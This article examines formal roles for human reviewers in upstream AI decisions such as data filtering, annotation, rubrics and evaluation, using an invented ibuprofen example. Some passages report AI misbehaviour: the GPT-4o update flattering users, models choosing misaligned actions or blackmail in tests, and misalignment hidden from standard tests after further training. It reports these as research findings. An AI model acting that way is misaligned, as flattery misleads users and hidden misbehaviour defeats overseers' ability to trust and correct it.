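# Formal roles for human judgment in choosing training data, designing annotation and setting evaluations

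## Decisions people make before a model is trained or released

Upstream decisions are the choices about training data, annotation or evaluation that people make before a developer trains or releases a model. In formal roles for human judgment, people assess these decisions under rules that bind the developer in advance. Human oversight in the usual sense comes later, when somebody watches a finished AI system at work and steps in when it errs.

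A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting one fragment (a token) at a time. To build one, developers usually collect and filter text, decide how much of each source to use, and run a very long first round of training on the result. They then turn the raw model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, before testing it and deciding whether to release it.

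Suppose a company is building a general assistant, and a year from now a man who takes lisinopril for his blood pressure will ask it whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back. A pharmacist would first ask about his kidneys and his other medicines, because ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and the combination can harm the kidneys. Whether the assistant mentions any of this depends on choices that people at the company and its suppliers make long before he asks.

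### Labour, judgment and authority

People use the phrase "human input" for three different activities: labour, judgment and authority. Labour is producing the material, such as writing an answer, picking the better of two, or ticking a box. Judgment is saying what is good or wrong, as when a pharmacist reports that the labelling instructions favour reassuring answers over cautious ones. Authority is deciding what to do, such as whether to change those instructions.

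In practice, developers divide this work among different people. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, audited the public documents of six model families, including InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank the model's answers, and screened them partly by how often their ratings matched those of its own researchers. The contractors used a good deal of judgment on each item, but the researchers had already decided that the ranking should favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers. Across the six families, Chalkidis concludes that the development team most likely chose the objectives on the company's behalf, though who chose them is undocumented in half of the cases.

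### Collecting and filtering text

Most training text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of around 250 billion pages. Developers discard most of this web text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) breaks every selection method into a utility function, which gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which uses that number to keep, drop or repeat the document. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that works this way. If a developer keeps only pages that score above 0.9 for resemblance to Wikipedia, a person has chosen both Wikipedia as the standard and 0.9 as the cutoff.

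The fullest public record of such choices comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text and languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original documents. The team then trained a classifier to score the remaining pages. It used collections of questions with answers and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, and a sample of general web text as bad examples. People chose these examples but did not grade the 9.7 billion pages. The classifier's scores measured how closely each page resembled the examples.

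The scores determine which documents are removed and how often the others are repeated. In one curve the team gives as an illustration, the lowest-scoring 40 per cent of documents are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

Small rules of this kind could matter to the man with the sore back. When the Olmo team filtered scientific PDFs, it dropped documents that were more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it would also remove a dosing handbook that consists mostly of tables. Filters can also suppress legitimate text in African American English, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

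Filtering personal data required more human judgment. The Olmo team asked annotators to label documents and work out which document types were unsuitable for the public and which personal details mattered. A rule based on these judgments could keep a published case report on lisinopril but should remove a patient's discharge letter. Two of Google's Gemma models then applied the scheme to the whole collection, and the filter removed 4.9 per cent of it.

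Data teams of researchers and engineers usually make these decisions. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 people from nine organisations. They were mostly engineers, architects and researchers, but also included research managers, a product owner, a quality lead and a data manager. The sample leans towards autonomous driving, so it is only a rough guide to who makes the final decisions at a language-model company.

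The public record of these decisions varies widely in detail. Olmo's thresholds are public. Commercial developers publish summaries of their training content, which EU law now calls for. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists quality filtering, removal of duplicates and safety filtering as steps before training. Anthropic (2026), in its summary for Claude Opus 5, names its web crawler and gives a collection period from March 2024 to July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, in its outside assessment *Claude Opus 5*, judges that Anthropic's summaries on the whole describe the data only at a high level.

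### The data mixture and the first training

A data mixture is the set of proportions in which different sources enter the training text: so much science, so much computer code, so much from forums. The Olmo team set its mixture largely by calculation. It trained a swarm of tiny models, about five for every source, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the right answers on a set of test tasks. From the results it fitted a formula for each task that estimates the error *f* for any set of weights *w*. It then searched for the weights that make the average error smallest:

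minimise (1/*T*) · [*f*₁(*w*) + … + *f*_T(*w*)], where the weights add up to 1 and no source repeats more than roughly four to seven times.

The large choice left to people is which *T* tasks go into the average. On web text, the method gave more weight to science, mathematics and software. Average performance improved, although performance on 13 of the 54 tasks got slightly worse. When the team swapped in task sets that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the method produced mixtures that favoured those abilities. If the company in the invented case has no health questions among its tasks, pages about drug interactions gain weight only to the extent that they help with other tasks. The research lead who approved the task list may never have thought about medicines.

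Pretraining, the first stage of training, then runs for weeks. Olmo's larger model, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, including some shorter later stages. Building the base model used over 90 per cent of the project's computing, which makes the data mixture hard to change afterwards. The team therefore tested material for the later stages in small runs. It trained briefly on half candidate data and half web text, compared the result with a run on web text alone, and kept the sources that helped. For mathematics it tested 25 sources in 80 such runs. Research leads and data teams typically make these decisions, which are recorded in a table of proportions and the training logs, both public in Olmo's case.

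Developers now say that the mixture of training data affects a model's conduct as well as its skill. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment, meaning its tendency to act as intended, to changes ranging from "the composition of our pre-training data" to grading in later training. The statement does not separate the effect of the data from that of the other changes.

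### Post-training: demonstrations, preferences and rubrics

After pretraining, a model continues text. Given a question about ibuprofen, it might produce another forum post asking the same thing. Developers use post-training to teach it to answer, and they often write down beforehand how it should answer in a model specification, which some call a constitution.

The first decisions concern demonstrations, the examples of good answers that the model learns from. Somebody has to choose who writes them and what a good one looks like. In the invented case, a product manager wants short, direct replies, but a pharmacist under contract writes a longer one that asks about kidney disease. The post-training lead has to pick between them, and that choice will affect thousands of the model's other answers.

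Preference data comes from annotators who compare two answers and mark the better one. Companies often hire annotators through vendors. The Turkish news site Bianet describes firms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier that recruit coders, lawyers and other professionals to write prompts and grade outputs. These data workers, people paid to label, write, rank or check data, work within an annotation framework, which consists of the categories, instructions, examples, quality checks and the rule for combining labels. One worker on a project for a leading AI lab told Bianet that the grading criteria kept changing and that the client cut the time allowed for each task. Hers is a single account, but it describes a client setting the terms that workers applied.

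Developers measure how much annotators disagree. Suppose two people each mark 80 of 100 answers safe and 20 unsafe, and give the same mark on 80 of them. They would match on about 68 by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of annotator agreement, counts only the agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. High agreement means that the annotators read the instructions the same way, but the instructions may still be wrong.

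People choose the aggregation rule that turns annotators' differing labels into one. Suppose two annotators prefer the answer "Yes, a few days is fine" because it is direct, and a third, a former nurse, prefers "Check with your pharmacist first, and here is why". Under majority vote, the model learns the first answer.

Developers also decide what annotators should prioritize. Chalkidis recounts that OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A direct answer might well be preferred to a cautious one under the first instruction and rejected in favour of it under the second. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

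Rubrics make the standard explicit. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which somebody or something scores an answer, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to school assessment. Criteria can be graded scales or plain yes-or-no items. For the ibuprofen question a physician might write:

- asks about kidney disease or other medicines (5 points)
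- explains that ibuprofen can weaken blood pressure tablets (4 points)
- mentions an alternative such as paracetamol (3 points)

An answer that meets the first and last items scores 8 out of 12. Chen and colleagues describe developers using rubrics both to test models and to train them, so this score can become the reward that the model learns to increase. A person may do the scoring, but increasingly an LLM judge does it. This is a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. In that case, the physician supplies judgment by writing the criteria. Whoever owns the rubric decides whether the kidney item keeps its 5 points in the next revision.

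Training can also combine competing rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers on several signals at once (correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its model specification, and whether users like them) and that the signals' relative weights shape the resulting model. Giving users' approval more weight would tend to favour the answer "a few days is fine".

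Most records of these decisions stay inside the company, including instructions, rubrics, labels and weights. Chalkidis found good public accounts of annotation in the early documents of three of the six model families, and little or nothing in later documents. Only Anthropic published its preference data, releasing about 160,000 comparisons in 2022.

### Evaluation and release

Before release, a developer decides what to test, how to score it and what result is good enough. The choice of judge alone can change the score. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a rubric-based test of Chinese medical models, compared two LLM judges on 11 models. For every model, GPT-5.1 under strict instructions found fewer criteria met than a judge the researchers had tuned to physicians' ratings. The two judges ranked the models similarly but not identically. If a company requires its assistant to meet 80 per cent of the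 medication criteria, the evaluation lead's choice of judge may determine whether it passes.

Before deciding whether to release a model, OpenAI says it considers automated tests, safety tests that can block a launch, trials with a small share of users, and hands-on sessions in which experienced staff get a feel for the model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well in the automated tests and users in the trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later said that launching the update was the wrong call and promised to let qualitative findings like the testers' block a release. The testers had given their judgment, but the decision belonged to whoever approved the launch, whom OpenAI's account identifies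 only as "we".

The public record for a major model is usually a system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the release decision process, and its summary describes the decision as the company's own, "informed by the testing" in the card.

### How much of the work models now do

Models did most of the work on Olmo's training data, if the measure is the number of items handled. Classifiers sorted the web pages and Gemma models looked for personal data. In the 100-billion-token stage that follows pretraining, the sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic make up about 57 per cent of the tokens. For the version of Olmo trained to reason step by step, other models wrote most of the demonstrations. The team built 200,000 preference pairs without asking anyone for a preference. It paired an answer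 from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, and counted the strong model's answer as better. An LLM judge scored chat answers between 0 and 1 during the last stage of training.

People made fewer decisions, but these had wider effects. They chose the models that wrote and judged the training data, and the tests used to adjust the data mixture. They removed demonstrations whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values", which required someone to interpret that phrase. They also asked candidate versions what they call "vibe-test" questions before choosing one.

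It is harder to establish how far this holds for commercial models. Chalkidis reads the reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as acknowledging that models already produced most of their alignment training data. He notes that the documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how their developers used human labels, if they used any. Chen and colleagues describe methods in which language models also write the rubrics, and some in which a model develops its own criteria as it trains. Developers still use human labour, however. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, of July 2026, still has a section on crowd workers. Bianet puts Mercor's gross revenue at about $2 billion a year by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier, so spending on human work can evidently grow even as the human share of labels shrinks.

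A company that followed the Olmo recipe could train its assistant on the ibuprofen question without anyone reading the answers. A stronger model would write the good answer, a weaker one would write the bad answer, and a judge model would score the assistant's own attempts. People would still have chosen the models, the judge's instructions and the pass mark, though probably without any particular medicine in mind.

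## What makes a reviewer's role formal

Suppose the company building the health assistant asks its contract pharmacist what she thinks of the labelling instructions, and she replies that they favour reassuring answers over cautious ones. But the company chose when to ask her and what to show her, nobody there has to read her reply, and the company may not ask her next time.

Her role becomes formal when a rule that binds the company settles six things in advance:

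- the matter: which upstream decision she reviews
- the moment: when she reviews it, while the company can still change it
- the information: what she sees
- the decision right: what she may do, from reading a draft to stopping it
- the duty to reply: what the company owes her in return
- the record: what the company writes down and keeps

This is a working definition, because researchers have not settled on one. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) reviewed participatory AI, the effort to involve people outside the development team in building AI systems. They found no consensus on a minimum standard for judging it, and suggested looking at reciprocity, reflexivity, empowerment and duration. Those qualities matter to the people involved, but reflexivity is much harder to guarantee in a contract than ten working days and a written answer.

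### What each element adds

The pharmacist's contract might cover the labelling instructions and the rubric for medication questions. She would receive the full draft and 200 sample answers ten working days before annotators begin, and could comment on any part. The post-training lead would have to reply to each comment in writing before the annotators start, and the company would keep the draft, comments and replies together.

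American city planning provides some of the best evidence of what happens when one of these elements is missing. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. Her *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) described how officials involved residents in this and similar programmes.

If no rule defines what reviewers are consulted on, the developer can steer them towards harmless subjects. Arnstein describes public housing programmes that used tenant groups to promote clean-up campaigns, which diverted tenants from arbitrary evictions and three-month waits for a new window in winter. The company could likewise ask the pharmacist about the tone of the answers and never mention the rubric.

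Timing was the problem in Philadelphia. The city wrote an application of more than 400 pages and then, at a hastily called meeting, asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened to protest unless they got a couple of weeks to read it and propose changes, and the city agreed. Similarly, if the pharmacist first sees the instructions after annotators have labelled 200,000 answers, the company has to pay for relabelling before it can act on her advice.

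Reviewers also need information they can use. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents asked why the city planned four small playgrounds for the white half of a neighbourhood and two for the black half. An official answered with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the city had fairer options within its budget.

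People's right to make decisions tends to weaken when the rules don't define it. Federal standards required only that citizens have "clear and direct access to the decision-making process", and many mayors took this to mean that citizens could be limited to giving advice. Arnstein warned that residents might discover this limit only after a year of meetings.

The duty to reply is harder to defend from her examples, because consultation sometimes worked without it. When local shopkeepers in Denver overcharged residents, planners assumed the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed on new credit institutions instead. But this depended on the planners being willing to listen. A duty to reply requires even an unwilling post-training lead to explain why the reassuring answers stay.

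Without a record, nobody can later check what role a reviewer had. Chalkidis often could not tell who had chosen a model's training objectives because records were missing. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI projects, includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people or frontline staff can influence decisions. It excludes user testing that lacks such influence.

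### From being informed to deciding alone

Decision rights can be ranked by what each one stops the developer from doing. The table applies this ranking to the pharmacist and gives the nearest rung on Arnstein's ladder, which ranks eight levels of citizen participation by how much power citizens hold.

| The pharmacist's right | What the company can no longer do | Nearest rung on Arnstein's ladder |
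|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Keep the instructions from her | Informing |
| To comment | Decide before hearing her view | Consultation |
| To be answered | Ignore her view without giving a reason | No separate rung |
| To set the agenda | Refuse to discuss a subject she raises | Part of partnership |
| To co-decide | Decide without her vote | Placation if others can simply outvote her, partnership if they have to negotiate |
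| To veto | Go ahead over her objection | Partnership or delegated power |
| To decide | Make the decision itself | Delegated power or citizen control |

The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder, manipulation and therapy, give participants no rights. Manipulation includes rubber-stamp committees, whose members lend their names to a plan. In therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. Arnstein describes a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to a local agency, whose board invited him to child-care classes. A company would be doing something similar, though much less serious, if it responded to annotators' complaints about its instructions by retraining the annotators.

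The order of the rights is only approximate. A veto lets the pharmacist block an instruction that discourages questions about kidney disease, but not add one that encourages them. Strong roles therefore combine several rights. In Philadelphia the residents' council won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the power to propose its own plans. The city agency could not send a plan to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The city council still kept a final veto under federal law. A pharmacist with a veto over the rubric is in a similar position if an executive can drop the rubric.

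Arnstein's ladder is also broader than a formal role, because it ranks the power of poor and excluded residents over a whole programme. She wanted that power to grow, and she conceded that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the residents nor those in power were a single bloc. A decision right covers one decision at a time, so the same pharmacist could sensibly hold a veto over the medication rubric, a right to comment on the quality filter and no say over computer code in the data mixture.

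*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides participation into work, consultation and justice. Work includes labelling images for pay and classifying photos, unpaid, to pass a website's security check. People who do this work have no right to make decisions, however much they contribute. Sloane and colleagues want them to be asked for consent, offered alternatives and compensated, which would improve their position but give them no say over the categories they apply.

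In their account, consultation means short projects in which designers ask for views at particular points. It usually corresponds to a right to comment. Participation as justice means long partnerships built on trust and mutual benefit, and it has no single place on the scale. A company could work with a patients' group for ten years and still make every decision itself, while a reviewer who meets the team once could hold a veto. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can practise participation as justice, and say that in a corporate setting it can look almost like a contradiction in terms. A formal role requires less, since it can work between parties who do not trust each other.

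### What 80 projects let people decide

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined what participants could influence in practice. They searched computing and AI conferences for papers that described building an AI system with participatory methods, and found 80. The systems included predictive models, recommenders and robots, in fields from education to healthcare. The researchers classified each project by why it involved people, what those people could influence, who they were and how they took part. They also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

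Participants mostly influenced the user interface. All 80 projects let them shape it, for example how the system explained its outputs. Eight let them comment on the model's type, features, objective or classification threshold. Eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, but none of the 80 let them rule out AI as the solution.

Most involvement was also brief and controlled by the project leaders, who chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only 18 projects worked with the same people more than once, and three involved community members throughout. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values through surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 did so only once. One interviewee admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues argue that it isn't always, because token participation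 can exploit people or take the place of something more substantial.

These figures probably overstate participation in the field, since the sample contains only projects that presented themselves as participatory. They also don't measure how many participants had a formal role, because the four questions did not cover replies or records. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (Gautam, 2024) reports that ten of the projects let participants set scope and purpose, but the original paper gives eight, or 10 per cent.

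Later reviews do not directly update Delgado's findings. *RelAItionship Building* (2025) counts papers by kind of participant, listing 24 that involved people who use a system's decisions and 14 that involved people subject to them. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) judges most participatory efforts to be limited in scope. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) applies Arnstein's ladder to AI and concludes that traditional practice reaches informing or consultation at best. These last two judgments agree with Delgado's findings, but neither is supported by a comparable count.

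### Oversight, documentation, audits and meaningful human control

Human oversight of a running system can be as formal as an upstream role, but it comes later. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system. In one of the paper's examples, software checks head scans for bleeding and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. She can correct a missed bleed, but other people decided earlier which scans to train the software on and what counted as bleeding.

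The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Gaube and colleagues include "systemic" oversight, in which somebody studies a system's errors over weeks and may have it retrained. Retraining brings new upstream decisions, and the rules for those decisions determine whether the radiologist has a say in them. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk systems in use, but that requirement alone would not give her a say in retraining.

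Documentation supplies information and a record, two of the six elements. A datasheet describes a dataset and a model card describes a model, and Birhane and colleagues list both among the tools of participatory AI. The pharmacist might learn from a datasheet that a filter had removed documents with many tables, including her dosing handbook, but she could do nothing about it unless another rule let her object. The datasheet would be much more useful to her if she saw a draft before the filter ran.

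Auditors usually examine a decision too late to change it. The AI Accountability Lab could criticise Anthropic's summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, but by then Anthropic had trained the model. Even auditors with wide access and strong powers may have no role in choosing the data. They would gain one if the developer had to respond to their findings before choosing data for its next model.

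Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea, from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two necessary conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate a failure to track facts with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier gave correct answers until it was shown a husky in the snow.

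The *tracing* condition requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Responsibility can go back to an earlier choice, as when we blame a drunk driver's crash on the decision to drink.

Both conditions apply to the earlier stages of development, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want ethics to shape technology while its design can still change. But the conditions describe a system together with the people around it, whereas a formal role describes how those people make a decision. A system may track its designers' own reasons, so a company could satisfy both conditions without consulting a pharmacist. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals.

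Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons do not always favour one action over another. A short answer about ibuprofen saves the user time, while a longer one can warn him about the risk to his kidneys, and sensible people could weigh these benefits differently. Telling the system to respond to the relevant reasons therefore does not settle which answer it should give. A formal role does not show which answer is right either, but it establishes who chooses and what they must explain.

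### Hard cases

An annotator who labels 10,000 answers under fixed instructions has no formal role in the upstream decision. Her labels may affect the model more than anything the pharmacist writes, and she arguably helps choose the training data. She uses her judgment on every answer, but she applies categories that somebody else chose. If the instructions count reassurance as helpful, she has to mark reassuring answers as helpful. Her position resembles that of the workers behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Birhane and colleagues, more than 49,000 people in 167 countries sorted and checked its roughly 14 million images. The annotator would gain a modest formal role if she could challenge an instruction and the company had to reply on the record before sending her the next batch.

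In the physician's ibuprofen rubric, the kidney item was worth 5 points, the blood pressure item 4 and the alternative 3. One answer met the first two items and scored 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. Another met the last two and scored 7 out of 12, or 58 per cent. Engineers then cut the kidney item from 5 points to 1, which changed the first answer's score to 5 out of 8, or 63 per cent, and the second's to 7 out of 8, or 88 per cent.

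The engineers have reversed the ranking without changing a word the physician wrote. If the score serves as a reward, training will now push the model toward the answer that leaves out the kidneys. Her formal role covered, at most, the wording of the criteria. To protect her judgment, the rule would also have to cover the weights and apply again whenever someone wants to change them.

Survey participants usually have even less of a formal role. A company may ask thousands of people how its assistant should behave, as OpenAI has done, but answering a questionnaire does not by itself entitle anyone to a reply. The company also writes the questions. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers most often asked for small playgrounds. Most did not know what else they could have had, and she suspects they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible.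 A survey could give participants a weak formal role, with a collective right to comment and be answered, if the company promised beforehand to publish the results and respond to them before making a specified decision.

A reviewer with a veto may still lack the information he needs to use it well. Suppose he can block the release of the health assistant but sees only a one-page summary, which reports that it passed 92 per cent of 1,000 health questions. It passed only 30 of the 50 questions about drug interactions, or 60 per cent. He can't see this from the overall figure, which includes the other 950 questions, so he has no reason to block the release.

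Whether the reviewer's role is formal depends on who controls the summary he receives. If the company can put whatever it likes in the summary, no rule determines what information he gets, so his role isn't formal. If a rule requires separate results for each kind of question and lets him ask for the underlying answers, his role is formal and his veto is worth having. Otherwise he risks being in the position Gaube and colleagues describe in oversight, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The company could even point to his approval if the assistant later hurt somebody.

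The last case is a lead researcher who chooses the data, the instructions and the pass mark alone. She decides everything, which would put her at the top of the scale, and she may decide wisely. She may also meet the tracing condition if she understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. But she makes these decisions as the developer. Her job description gives her authority over them but does not require the company to hear, answer or record anyone else's judgment.

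The company could instead give the pharmacist the final say over the medication rubric. She too would decide alone, but a rule would require the company to use her rubric or openly record that it had overruled her, rather than just reply.

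## The argument for giving reviewers a say before training

A company could reasonably ask why it should accept any such rule. It could release the health assistant, watch how it answers, and correct it afterwards. The argument for a formal role before training has four premises:

1. Upstream decisions shape a model's behaviour in ways that later review cannot cheaply undo.
2. These decisions contain value judgments that no metric settles.
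3. Reviewers notice things that metrics and developers miss.
4. Developers set aside judgment that has no formal standing when acting on it is costly.

The conclusion is that developers should give human reviewers a formal role in at least some upstream decisions.

### Premise 1: early choices are hard to undo

The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on dangerous knowledge. The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents on dual-use biology, research that could help somebody make a weapon as well as a medicine. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage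 of training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions written by experts, then tried to restore what was missing by training the filtered models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models that were trained on the material and then given safety training to suppress it. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the effects of the main suppression method, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. The filtering had no visible effect on unrelated abilities.

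So if a quality filter removes pharmacology handbooks, a little extra training may not fill the gap. But O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The company could similarly let its assistant look up the dosing handbook, but only if someone knew it was missing.

Knowledge may also be a special case. The team suspects that filtering works on precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and works less well on tendencies such as toxicity. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied tendencies in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of the same size, some of them on text that included about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AI systems, and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, and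 the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems chose it 9 per cent of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the figures were 34 and 9 per cent.

It is less clear that such documents have to go in early. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent when they added them throughout. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference with models of up to 3 billion parameters. They inserted short reflections on values into about a tenth of the documents. In moral dilemmas, the larger model made risky choices 19 percentage points less often if it had seen the reflections from the start than if it had seen the same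 ones only near the end. Late insertion was enough to help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training. The two teams used different documents and tests, and neither tried reinforcement learning, a reward-based training method that commercial developers use heavily.

The obvious objection is that post-training can override much of what pretraining taught. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on their test of compassion, against 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Anthropic reports that training on a small set of chats in which Claude advises users about ethical dilemmas cut harmful actions to zero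 in tests where the model works by itself with tools. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer resort to blackmail in the company's tests.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an early study from Anthropic, suggests that this can take little data. The researchers had one Claude model write training data to correct an unfinished version of a stronger one. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on a set of ten known problems, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive much more reinforcement learning.

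Later training can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that began to misbehave more widely after researchers trained them on insecure computer code. The researchers then trained them on harmless answers, and the more of these they added, the better the models did on standard tests. But the models still misbehaved when the prompt set up a coding task.

Later training also affects some preferences more than others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave models a preference for cheese and a preference for America, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. After a control run with harmless prompts, the cheese preference stayed at 90 per cent or higher, while the American one ended between 19 and 89 per cent. Pretraining can have uneven effects too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment with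 artificial data in which researchers showed a model more misaligned answers during pretraining. This roughly doubled the spread of later bad training on the hardest task, from about 7 to 15 per cent, but made almost no difference on the easiest.

So post-training can change a great deal, but choosing its data is also an upstream decision. If 2,400 examples can change how a model behaves, whoever approves them has a lot of influence. The objection is therefore a reason to give the pharmacist a say over post-training data before asking her about web pages. The easy repairs also dealt with failures that people already knew how to test for. The company could probably correct its ibuprofen answer easily once it knew the answer was wrong. Premise 1 holds best for missing knowledge and for problems nobody has thought to look for.

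### Premise 2: the choices contain value judgments

O'Brien and colleagues needed a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable biology, and used an existing set of test questions as their target instead of trying to define one themselves. They point out that a developer releasing a real model has to define such boundaries carefully, and that grey areas usually remain because a doctor and an attacker can use the same fact.

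The test of animal compassion raises a similar difficulty. It covers topics such as farming and wildlife management, and a model that refuses to discuss them scores badly. A farmer and an animal charity might agree on how to score every answer and still disagree about whether a developer should want a higher score.

Many upstream decisions, such as removing exact duplicates or garbled text, involve values only slightly. Premise 2 is about the rest. A practical objection to it is that a developer can train on several datasets, test the results and keep the best.

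That works once somebody has decided what "best" means. Chen and colleagues scored each training method by how much of the distance it covered between a model's starting score and a perfect one:

share of the gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

A model that goes from 40 to 55 out of 100 has closed 15/60, or 0.25, of the gap to 100. Suppose the company tries two datasets and runs two tests, one for warning people about drug interactions and one for not frightening people who are in no danger. Dataset A closes 0.64 of the gap on warnings and 0.04 on false alarms. Dataset B closes 0.25 on both. A has the higher ordinary average, 0.34 to 0.25. But the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, is √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16 for A and 0.25 for B, so B ranks higher on that measure.

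The researchers chose the geometric mean because it rewards methods that improve everything. That seems sensible, but it involves deciding whether a large gain for one group of users can make up for neglecting another. Adding more tests would not remove that decision, since somebody has to choose and combine those too. The decision is unnecessary only if one dataset does at least as well as the others on every test that anybody cares about.

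Premise 2 doesn't say who should make these judgments. The company's managers could go on making them, as they mostly do now.

### Premise 3: reviewers notice what others miss

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company's customer-support chatbot. The first version relied on the company's manuals, and its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The engineers rebuilt the system around human-written procedures and gave the staff a web page for updating topics and logging questions the chatbot had failed to resolve.

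The staff evidently knew things that the manuals left out. But the evidence covers only one chatbot and comes from diaries by two of the engineers who built it, and the engineers discovered the mismatch only after making a prototype. The case supports the claim that frontline workers have useful knowledge, but it leaves open whether they could have spotted the trouble by reading a plan.

Metrics miss things. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, a model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25 per cent. To address this, they dropped items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and used a second format that did not show the choices together.

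People are noisy judges, however. In DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared ways of selecting training text, human ratings of document quality poorly predicted which documents made better models. How much this matters depends on what reviewers are asked to do. If five reviewers independently check a flawed labelling instruction, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If each also has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a sound instruction, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent.

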